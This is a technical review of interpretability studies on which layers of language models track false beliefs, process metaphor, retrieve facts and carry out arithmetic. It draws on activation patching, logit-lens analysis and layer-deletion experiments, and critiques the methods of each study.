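*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that choosing a view and fetching an answer happen at different depths. The study used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each.

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and moves to Elm Avenue while she watches. Alice will look for the truck on Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is outdated only in the first.

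The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the second story into the first. A head that carries the answer would change nothing, because both answers are Elm Avenue. A head that carries "her belief is up to date" should push the model toward the truck's current location in the first story, Juniper Lane. They measured this push as

s = [f′(Juniper) − f′(Elm)] − [f(Juniper) − f(Elm)]

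where f is the model's score for a word before conversion to a probability, and f′ is the score after the copying. If Elm leads by 4 before and by 1 afterwards, s is 3. Other pairs of stories keep the status of the belief the same and change the answer, which identifies the heads that fetch it.

The main group of heads sensitive to an outdated belief was at layers 29 to 35, and the main group that retrieved the answer was at layers 36 to 46. The two patterns of effects across all 1,920 heads correlated only weakly (r = 0.21). When both the belief's status and the answer changed, the sum of the two patterns predicted the result almost perfectly (r = 0.98). In Gemma-2-27B-it, the two groups appeared in the same order and the fit was nearly the same.

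The later heads also depend on the earlier signal. Sahin and colleagues computed the average difference in the residual stream after layer 41 between outdated and up-to-date beliefs, and subtracted it from the stream in false-belief stories. Heads at layers 42 to 46 then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one.

These findings extend to tasks that don't involve minds. The researchers replaced Alice with a photograph taken before or after the truck moved, and with Python code in which `b` is either an independent copy of the list `a` (`b = a.copy()`) or a second name for it (`b = a`). After a change to `a`, only the independent copy is outdated. The pattern of heads for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the one for photographs and at 0.87 with the one for code. Steering along the direction measured on photographs changed belief answers slightly more than steering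 along the direction measured on beliefs. Transfer was weaker elsewhere. On photograph questions, the code direction had only 23% of the effect of the photograph direction.

This makes the belief maps from localizers harder to interpret. Units that carry the general signal would respond to both outdated photographs and false beliefs, so a localizer that strictly compares the two should exclude them, even though the model uses the signal to answer belief questions. The pooled score used by Tsvilodub and colleagues could still select these units, because most of its control texts involve nothing outdated. That may be why the belief units they found also mattered for tracking the contents of boxes.

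*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution about specificity. The researchers estimated each weight's importance for false-belief questions by averaging the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. They excluded weights important for ordinary text and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights, about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, clearly lowered theory-of-mind scores, while random changes did not.

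But the same change impaired the ability to copy text exactly and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The sensitive weights were mainly in the parts of attention that compute q and k, where they affect how a model uses word positions. A model that can't track positions will do badly on stories about who saw what, so the lower scores on those stories don't imply that these weights store anything about minds.

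### Metaphor and the N400

*Large Language Models Encode Theory-of-Mind Individual Differences*, a conference poster by Lombardi, Battaglini and colleagues (2026), compares individual model layers with brain recordings from an earlier experiment in which people read physical and mental metaphors. It focuses on the N400, a negative shift in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually larger when the word is unexpected. The researchers compared the third of participants who were best at judging mental states from photographs of eyes with the third who were worst.

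Surprisal, −log p(word), measures how unexpected a word is to a model, and is high when the model gave the word a low probability. Researchers normally compute it from the final output, but Lombardi and colleagues computed it at every layer of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Minerva-7B, in base and instruction-tuned versions. They then tested how well each layer's surprisal predicted the voltage at different moments.

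Surprisal reproduced the difference in timing between the two groups of readers. The layers that matched best varied substantially between models, so the study doesn't support a common depth for metaphor. Instruction tuning changed the match mainly for readers with stronger theory of mind when they read physical metaphors. This is surprising, since mental metaphors should depend more on theory of mind.

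The method is also limited as a guide to where interpretation happens, because a layer can predict the N400 by capturing how expected a word is, whether or not the model has worked out the metaphor. With 32 layers and, say, 20 time points, a 5% threshold would also give about 32 matches by chance for each model, group and type of metaphor. The researchers compared their correlations with shuffled data, but a threshold applied separately to each layer and time point would still let many of these chance matches through.

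The paired design of Sahin and colleagues would test irony more directly. One prompt could contain an ironic remark with the options "A: ironic, B: literal", and another a literal remark with the options reversed, so that the correct answer to both is A. Copying activity that encodes the speaker's intent from the second prompt to the first should change the answer to B, while copying activity that encodes only the letter should leave it at A. Repeating this at each layer would show whether the late activity found by the communicative-intent localizer reflects the interpretation of the remark or the choice of a letter.

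### Where a belief forms and where the answer is fetched

The belief studies agree fairly well on the order of the steps and less well on their exact depth.

| Study | Model | What the layers contain | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | heads from which a probe can read the character's belief | middle |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2 and Pythia | residual stream from which a probe can read it | from the middle on |
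| Steele and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | directions that store a believed or real value | 0.25–0.75 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | links between character, object and drink, at the story's tokens | 0.25–0.48 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | marker for the right drink, at the final token | 0.43–0.65 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | fetching of the answer word | 0.65–0.70 |
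| Sahin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | heads that signal an outdated belief, at the final token | 0.60–0.73 |
| Sahin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | heads that fetch the answer | 0.75–0.96 |

Llama has already retrieved its answer at a depth where Qwen's heads still indicate whether the belief is outdated. The models differ in size and the stories in difficulty, but the two studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues looked for the first layers at which the final token contains the answer word. Sahin and colleagues counted every head that influences the answer, including those that only strengthen an answer already in place.

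The layers where a belief forms are harder to determine than the layers where the model fetches the answer. In the story about Bob and Carla, the model links Bob to the beer at the token "beer", before it has read the question. A localizer that reads only the last token misses this step. Sahin and colleagues' finding has a similar limitation, because they copied activity only at the final token. The conclusion that Alice's belief is outdated affects the answer in layers 29 to 35, but the heads there might either reach that conclusion themselves or pass it on from earlier, when the model read that she had left.

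The middle and late belief units that Tsvilodub and colleagues identified fit this sequence. At the last token, we would expect the choice of whose view to report to appear in earlier layers and the retrieved answer in later ones, with little trace of how the story's facts were linked. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer word is in place after layer 56, which leaves 24 layers to turn it into a prediction. On these simple stories, then, activity that first appears in the last few layers comes too late to be working out a character's belief.

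## What early and late layers contribute when layers are skipped, swapped or deleted

In the stories about Bob and Carla, Llama had fetched the answer word by layer 56 of 80. Researchers have removed or reordered whole layers and measured how the model's predictions changed, to find out what layers at different depths do in general. The results suggest that early and middle layers record information the model can use when processing later words, while late layers mostly help predict the next word. Most of these experiments used ordinary text or mathematics problems, so the results apply to irony and false belief only if models use their layers in much the same way for those tasks.

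### Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. These models date from 2019 to 2023 and have at most 6.9 billion parameters. Their most probable next token stayed the same 72% to 95% of the time. Changes to the middle layers did the least harm.

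The arithmetic of the residual stream helps explain why a swap can be harmless. Let f₁(h) and f₂(h) be what two neighbouring layers add when they receive the stream h. The stream then leaves the pair as

usual order: h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

reverse order: h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h))

If both additions are small compared with h, each line is roughly h + f₁(h) + f₂(h). Deleting a layer removes one of the additions, and in the middle layers it did more harm than swapping. The approximation fails when a layer depends heavily on what its neighbour has just written, so such dependence seems to be uncommon in the middle of these models. Layers may still depend on more distant ones. The steps that Prakash and colleagues found in belief tracking are many layers apart, so swapping two neighbouring layers would not change their order.

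Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions of every model tested. Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the input vectors, because all later layers were trained to use its output. Swapping the last two layers was about as damaging in some models, but GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same.

Even when 95% of individual predictions stay the same, a longer answer is less likely to survive unchanged. If changes were independent, a 20-token answer would stay the same 36% of the time, and almost never if only 72% of predictions were kept. Ordinary text also contains many words that are easy to predict, so removing a layer that is essential for understanding irony could have little effect on the average. Tasks do differ in how much performance drops when a layer is missing.

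### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues hypothesize that models process text in four stages. Their evidence comes from 16 models, including small Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

Early layers combine the pieces of words and names, a process called detokenization. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 attends from the last piece of a split word, such as "refurbishments", to its first piece. It does not do this when the last four tokens are unrelated.

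During feature engineering, the middle layers build up information about meaning. A probe that judges whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences works best on these layers. The logit lens, applied at the same depth, still spreads probability over many possible next words. The model therefore has information about a word's meaning well before its prediction of the next word narrows.

Prediction ensembling starts around the middle of the stack and converts this information into candidates for the next token. The main evidence concerns individual MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activity. Multiplying w by the output matrix gives the neuron's effect x on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Lad and colleagues identify both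 kinds partly by the skew of these effects:

skew = mean((x − x̄)³) / s³

Here x̄ is the mean effect and s is the standard deviation. If a neuron raises 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the skew is about +32. If it lowers them instead, the skew is about −32.

Prediction neurons appear around the middle layers, are most common at about 85% of the model's depth, and become rarer in the last tenth. In the best Phi models they make up nearly 15% of a layer, several times the share in GPT-2 and Pythia. The logit lens output moves fastest toward the final prediction in the layers where these neurons become common, which fits their supposed role but does not establish it.

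Lad and colleagues also trained probes on such neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own prediction. This supports the idea that many neurons contribute to a prediction jointly. But the probes had an advantage over the model because they only had to learn this one distinction, while the model has to predict the whole token.

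The last stage is residual sharpening, in which the final layers remove information that is no longer needed and lower the scores of unlikely tokens. In these layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the vectors that the MLPs add are longest. Running a block of five layers from the second half twice concentrated the final probabilities on fewer tokens than in the unaltered model. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also raised some benchmark scores.

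Neuron labels depend only on a neuron's weights, which makes them less certain in the Llama and Qwen models. In these models, a neuron's activity can be strongly negative, and a suppression neuron then raises the scores it would otherwise lower. Lad and colleagues add that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens. Individual tokens may follow a different pattern.

### How much each layer adds

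Csordás and colleagues studied larger and newer models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with up to 405 billion parameters. Most of their results come from just 10 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Each problem contains many tokens, and the main patterns recur in several models, but 10 problems of one type are a narrow basis for claims about all text.

The simplest measure is a layer's relative contribution, the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the stream it receives:

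r(l) = ‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

Each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream should decline somewhat with depth, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the stream after l layers would be √l times as long as one addition. The relative contribution would then be about 0.22 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80.

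In Llama 3.1 70B, relative contributions stay fairly steady through the first half of the 80 layers, drop sharply near the middle instead of declining smoothly, and rise again in the last few. The drop is largest for attention. Accumulation alone cannot explain a sudden change, so the trained layers seem to do something different from the middle on.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the direction of each addition, using its cosine similarity with the stream:

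cos(x, h) = (x · h) / (‖x‖ ‖h‖)

The value is positive if the added vector x strengthens what is already in the stream, negative if it erases some of it, and near zero if it writes something unrelated. In Llama 3.1 70B, the value is close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative in the rest of the first half. It becomes positive near the middle, at about the depth where the relative contribution drops.

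This is consistent with the second half of the layers strengthening existing information. However, a layer that erases an old feature and writes a new one also has a negative cosine, which does not reveal the new feature. Adding a vector that points exactly along the stream would barely change the prediction, because the output step rescales the stream. Strengthening therefore changes a prediction only if some features gain more than others, and a single cosine does not show which ones do.

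One study compared models of different depth by training linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. It trained one map for each pair of layers, 1,344 in total. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth. The deeper model therefore seems to do similar processing in smaller steps, which supports comparing depth profiles by relative depth. The study tested only one pair of models, both from the same family.

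### The next word and the words after it

A small addition to the stream can still be important. Csordás and colleagues therefore skipped one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. If c(l) is what layer l normally adds and c′(l) what it adds after the skip, the change is

‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Each score was the largest value over all tokens and problems, so a single strong effect would be enough to make it high. Skipping a layer in the first half often strongly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later contributions much less, but changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. This means the late layers matter for the output but depend little on one another.

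The researchers next skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half now had hardly any effect, apart from a few at the very top. The same contrast was slightly weaker in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

Suppose a model reads "Mia moves Tom's keys from the bowl to the drawer while he is out. Tom will first look in the". At "Mia", the late layers predict the next word, perhaps "picks" or "says". That prediction is no longer useful once the text continues with "moves". To process later tokens, the model uses information from the early and middle layers about who Mia is and what she did with the keys. Skipping a late layer at every token before the final "the" should therefore do little harm, but skipping it at that "the" could change the answer.

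Part of this contrast follows from the design of a transformer. A later token can read an earlier token's stream only through attention, and attention in layer 60 reads what layers 1 to 59 have written. No layer follows the last one, so later tokens cannot read what it wrote at "Mia", and only one layer can read what the second-to-last layer wrote. A layer's influence on later tokens must therefore fall to zero at the last layer. But 39 layers above layer 41 of 80 could still use its output, so the early fall comes from training.

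The experiment also keeps the text fixed. When a model writes its own text, its late layers help choose each word, and that word influences everything that follows. If they shift the choice from "literal" to "ironic", the rest of the reply will build on "ironic".

Belief tracking in Llama-3-70B-Instruct fits this division quite well, since the model links the story's facts in the first half of its layers and retrieves the answer in the second. This retrieval is work on the current answer, but it involves more than a small adjustment of probabilities. The conclusion that the second half only refines a prediction is therefore too strong if it rules out retrieval or inference there.

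Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, suggests why late layers pass so little on. Each token's stream has to store context for later tokens and also predict the next one. Kim trained probes to identify the previous token from the current token's stream in a standard 12-layer model with 92 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. The probes typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 12% at layer 10 but only 2% at layer 12. The last two layers apparently replace information about the previous token with information about the next one.

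Kim also trained models with separate layers for storing context and predicting the next token. With 12 layers for each job, the context layers still held a record of the previous token at the top, where the probe's typical probability was 13%. A smaller version with six layers for each job used as much compute as the standard model and had as many parameters outside the vocabulary tables, but gave the correct next token about 7% more probability on average. Combining the two jobs in one vector therefore seems to make predictions worse. The previous token's identity is a very simple kind of context, though, and information about a speaker's intent might last longer.

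*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that late layers also have weak influence in models trained on protein sequences, and that this pattern becomes clearer as the models grow. Models that do not process proteins from left to right have a second region of weak influence in their early layers.

Csordás and colleagues found that one language model, Qwen 3 32B, differed from the others. Its early layers seem to work independently of one another, and it starts to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64, with a single layer bringing in most of that information. Its late layers still have little effect on later tokens, but activity at a relative depth of 0.65 could be part of processing the text in Qwen but part of preparing an answer in Llama.

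### When the prediction takes shape

Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to check what the second half of the layers does instead. In Llama 3.1 70B, the intermediate predictions begin to approach the final one near the middle, at about the depth where relative contributions drop. From there, the KL divergence falls and the five most probable tokens increasingly match the final five. This is good evidence that late layers shape the next-word prediction. However, a change in the top token from "literal" to "ironic" would also look like refinement, even if the model had only just detected the irony.

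*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) examines four models from 2019 to 2024 with a tuned lens, which applies a trained linear correction before the output step to catch predictions that the logit lens misses. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions.

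Some words reach the top of the model's list of likely next tokens in earlier layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. For facts that take three tokens to write, the first token appeared around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are written, as with "City" after "New York".

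The results for fixed answer options are the most relevant to communicative intent. With four examples in the prompt, the permitted options became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the model, and the model chose among them later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases by copying activity at the answer position from a question about sentiment into a knowledge question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the activity came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one.

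On the sentiment questions, Pythia ranked "positive" first on average until the last layer. This makes it more plausible that the late communicative-intent units reflect choosing a label such as "ironic". The tuned lens cannot show whether a model detected the irony earlier, because it only tracks the answer word.

Late changes are also common in newer models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured when each token's prediction settles. In five of six models, more than half the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. So a late peak for one task is harder to interpret in gpt-oss-20B, where most predictions are still changing at that depth anyway.

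A model can even lose a correct answer in its final layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of family relations to complete with a single word. On the longest chains, the logit lens showed the right answer up to half the time in the middle of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10% of the time at the end. The model's top choice was often a row of underscores, like a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained on. The relation was apparently available before the last layers, which then shifted the output towards a different form.

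### Whether harder questions use more layers

A problem with several steps might need more layers, because each step can use only results from the layers below it. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e(l):

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

A layer's importance is measured by how much skipping it affects later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, so it is higher when later layers matter more. For three layers, importances of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.75, while 1, 1 and 2 give 2.25.

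In tests with 20 examples per level, the score did not increase with the difficulty of MATH problems or with the number of steps in MQuAKE questions, which link up to four facts. The researchers also replaced single tokens' vectors with an uninformative average after a given layer, to see how long the model still needed them. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, and the numbers for later steps did not stay important for more layers than the others.

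*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some of these models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and write out long chains of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the relative depths for HellaSwag (everyday situations), GSM8K and AIME24 (competition mathematics), in that order.

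| Model | Cosine similarity turns positive | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| R1 version, 14B | 0.56, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.69, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95 |
| R1 version, 32B | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.92, 0.92 |

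Hu and colleagues conclude that neither harder tasks nor training on long reasoning makes models use more of their depth. The R1 versions look much like the originals, but on the cosine measure the change comes later for GSM8K than for HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models tested. It comes no later on the whole for AIME24, so the difference may reflect the type of text more than its difficulty. The three measures also place the change at different points, and the researchers acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the KL measure placed the change at 0.07 on GSM8K.

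A more basic problem is that these tests average over all the tokens of an answer. A written solution to a hard problem is mostly easy words and small steps, so its average token may need no more depth than the average token in a solution to an easy problem. Curth and colleagues avoided this by using stories with 2 to 10 family relations and requiring a single-word answer, such as "grandson". They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

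Most smaller models showed little difference between short and long chains. In four of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on stories with shorter chains. The models also generally spread the transfer of information between tokens over more layers when the chain was longer. This is limited evidence that some models use more depth for harder questions. However, accuracy on long chains was often poor, and a weak rise is harder to detect early.

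Training made a clearer difference. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models for this task, correct answers to longer chains appeared in later layers, but the models lost their general ability to produce language. When the researchers fine-tuned only the attention weights, the models kept that ability, and the answers appeared at similar depths for short and long chains. So the need to predict all kinds of text may limit how many layers are available for reasoning. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model had only a marginal effect.

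Models might also answer multi-step questions without working through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, copied vectors from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into another prompt and used the model's output to identify what the vectors contained. For two-step questions in Llama, the intermediate fact became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate fact at layer 5.6.

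Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later. More steps would then not require more layers, which could explain the flat depth scores. Some early answers may be good guesses, since a question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers. Liu and colleagues liken this early recall to intuition and find that it has a stronger effect in weaker models.

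Other tasks seem to need a minimum depth. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that select the relevant statements in lower layers and carry out the reasoning in higher ones. It also describes tasks that models fail if they have too few layers. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 open base models, the deeper ones scored higher even after accounting for layer width. The extra layers are therefore useful, although the flat depth scores don't show that models use them only for harder questions.

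## Which layers knowledge, retrieval and reasoning tasks need

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from several open models and measured how much performance fell on each kind of task. They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, and reasoning on deeper ones. Their results only partly support this, because they tested knowledge and retrieval mostly by having the model score given answers, and reasoning mostly by having it write a solution. The test method by itself changes which layers seem to matter.

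### One layer removed at a time

In the retrieval task, the model gets a list of pairs such as "scallops:84" and must return the value of one key. In HellaSwag, it must choose the ending that fits an everyday situation. MathQA has multiple-choice mathematics problems, and GSM8K requires a written solution. The table shows the largest drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest drop | Layers whose removal does the harm |
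|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-3.1-8B | given answers | 80 | first few |
| HellaSwag | LLaMA-3.1-8B | given answers | 30 or 50, depending on the measure | early |
| MathQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | given answers | 6 or 8, depending on the measure | early, some middle |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-3.1-8B | written solution | 60 or more | early and middle |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | written solution | more than 50 | 6, 23 and 35 |

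LLaMA-3.1-8B still retrieved values almost perfectly when any one of its later layers was removed. The collapse without the first layers is less informative. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer also ruined predictions on ordinary text, so the collapse does not show that retrieval happens there.

That result seems to depend on how hard the task is. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) introduced the task in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* and tested the instruction-tuned version of the same model. With 20 pairs in the list, it answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Removing one attention head in layer 16 lowered this to 76%, and removing one in layer 17 lowered it to 62%. The head in layer 17 mattered more as the list grew. Song and colleagues started from near-perfect accuracy, so they probably used an easier version in which other heads could compensate.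 They also found that the 2023 model LLaMA-1 7B retrieved less well without layer 8 or layer 10. Retrieval therefore also involves the middle layers, as in the belief stories that Prakash and colleagues analysed.

Knowledge tasks also seem to depend on middle and deeper layers, as well as early ones. When Song and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.1-8B supporting evidence for science questions, accuracy rose and removing a layer did less harm. The harm fell most for middle and deeper layers. One explanation is that those layers normally help recall the facts that the evidence supplied.

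### Scoring given answers and written ones

On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Song and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the scoring. Two of their methods compare the probabilities the model assigns to the available answers. Under these methods, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B lost accuracy mainly when an early layer was removed. When the models had to write an answer, removing middle and late layers also caused substantial drops.

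When a model writes out a solution, it reads its own earlier words as well as the question, so a wrong number in the second line can spoil every later step. Late layers help choose those words, so they have more influence here than when the model picks from given answers, which takes one comparison and doesn't depend on anything it has already written.

Removing layers should do the most harm on tasks that need very long solutions, and Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. As they removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on the AIME24 competition problems fell to near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. With two or three layers removed, a larger reasoning budget no longer helped the model much. A related model with one layer removed kept repeating that 17 divides 83521 − 17 and never finished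 the problem. AIME24 is also much harder than MMLU, so solution length may not be the only cause of the steeper drop.

Scoring given answers also ignores every token that is not an option. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two. This model still scored the right letter highest of the four on 66% of MMLU questions, compared with 68% for the full model. The experiment is much like applying a logit lens just past the middle of the stack. The right letter already scores above the three wrong ones there, but it may still rank below thousands of other tokens. Later layers would then have to raise it above those tokens, and comparing only the four letters cannot show whether they do.

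Other results from Bick and colleagues suggest that the format can matter even when answers are short. They removed 20 retrieval heads from Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on two versions of the ARC-Challenge science questions. Accuracy fell from 54.9% to 47.3% when they scored the full text of each answer, and from 84.3% to 49.3% in a chat version where the model generated its answer. They attribute the larger drop to the chat format, which requires the model to fetch more information from the prompt. So a middle layer may matter for written answers because it finds the relevant text, whether or not it does any reasoning.

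These results weaken the contrast between shallow knowledge and deep reasoning, because the tasks that Song and colleagues compare differ in format as well as content. MathQA requires mathematics, but when the model chose from given answers, removing any single layer lowered accuracy by no more than 8 points. This may be partly because LLaMA-3.1-8B had little accuracy to lose when it could not write out its working.

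### Layer 35 of Qwen3-8B

The sharp drops in Qwen3-8B occurred with both one and four worked examples before each GSM8K problem. The model's published configuration lists 36 layers, which puts the three critical layers at relative depths of about 0.17, 0.64 and 0.97. The first of these, layer 6, is clearly early, so even this model does not fit a simple account in which reasoning happens late.

Song and colleagues call layer 35 the final layer, which is correct if they count from zero, as software usually does. If they count from one, it is the second to last. Their wording doesn't show which convention they use, because they also call layer 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B final, which is wrong for a 32-layer model under either one.

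If layer 35 is the last, no other layer or later token can use its output. Its heads can still collect information from earlier tokens, such as a number to copy from the previous line. The model could depend on this copying in a solution where nearly every line reuses a number. But the layer can contribute to a chain of several steps only through the text the model writes. If layer 35 is the second-to-last, only one layer can use its output, so the conclusion is almost the same. The name "reasoning layer" is misleading because the results show only that the model needs this layer to write correct solutions.

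Removing certain single heads from layer 35 lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most others did little or no harm. Song and colleagues infer that a few reasoning heads dominate. In Qwen3-8B, each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, the vectors that determine what attention can find and copy, and they note that heads in the same group had similar effects. This similarity would be automatic if they removed the shared keys and values along with each head, because that would disable the whole group every time. If they removed only the part belonging to one head, the similarity would mean that several heads in the group are essential.

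Accuracy alone also can't distinguish a wrong answer from one in an unusable format. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed about an eighth of the heads from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Choosing the heads with a poor measure of importance left only 56% to 64% of answers in a usable format, while a better measure left more than 97%. A similar count for the critical heads in layer 35 would show how much of the 60-point drop comes from formatting.

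### Mathematics in LLaMA and Qwen

Song and colleagues report that reasoning relies on middle and deep layers in both Qwen and LLaMA. But when they examined LLaMA-3.1-8B more closely, using prompts that asked for step-by-step solutions, the model depended most on its early and middle layers. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained on that model's solutions, showed nearly the same pattern, though it was more accurate and slightly less sensitive to the loss of deeper layers.

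The distilled model also has no heads as critical as those in Qwen3-8B. Removing the most important head lowered the score by about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. If the test used all 1,319 GSM8K questions, 0.8 points is about ten questions. The largest of 32 such differences could easily be that big by chance.

In another test, Song and colleagues replaced attention output matrices in the distilled model with those of the original, one layer after another. Accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few replacements, then approached the original model's level as they replaced more. They conclude that early and middle layers are crucial for what distillation adds. Some of the initial drop may come from combining matrices that were not trained together.

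An earlier study agrees more with these results for LLaMA than with the general conclusion about deep layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the base model and versions with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. They zeroed the weights of one layer at a time. On GSM8K and competition problems, accuracy dropped most sharply at layers 15 and 18 in Llama (relative depths 0.50 and 0.59) and layer 23 in Qwen (0.86), counting from zero. The same layers were critical in nearly all versions, which is evidence against the idea that distillation moves reasoning to other depths.

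Layer 23 is critical in both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but this is probably a coincidence, because the first model has 28 layers and the second has 36.

Nepal and colleagues also had the models write answers to TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 10% to 30%, whereas removing a critical layer in mathematics lowered it by 60% to 80%. A task therefore doesn't depend on particular layers just because the model has to write an answer. However, TriviaQA answers are short, and the researchers accepted any response that contained the right name, so small errors had little effect on accuracy.

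Some of the damaged models' solutions suggest a problem with arithmetic rather than a general loss of reasoning. One question asks how long Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen wrote fluent text, found the right speed of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the right division, 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4.

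In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, with no written steps, and checked which digit had the highest probability as the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a layer near the middle caused a large drop in accuracy. Accumulated errors cannot explain this result, because the model had no earlier steps to get wrong and needed no special format. The drops also occurred at the same layers as those on GSM8K. These middle layers seem to matter at least partly for arithmetic, but the experiments don't show that they organize the steps of a solution.

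Code was also sensitive to the removal of a layer. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B produced far more unbalanced parentheses. News summaries were much less affected, except when removing a layer damaged the model's text in general. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code need exact operations that summaries don't.

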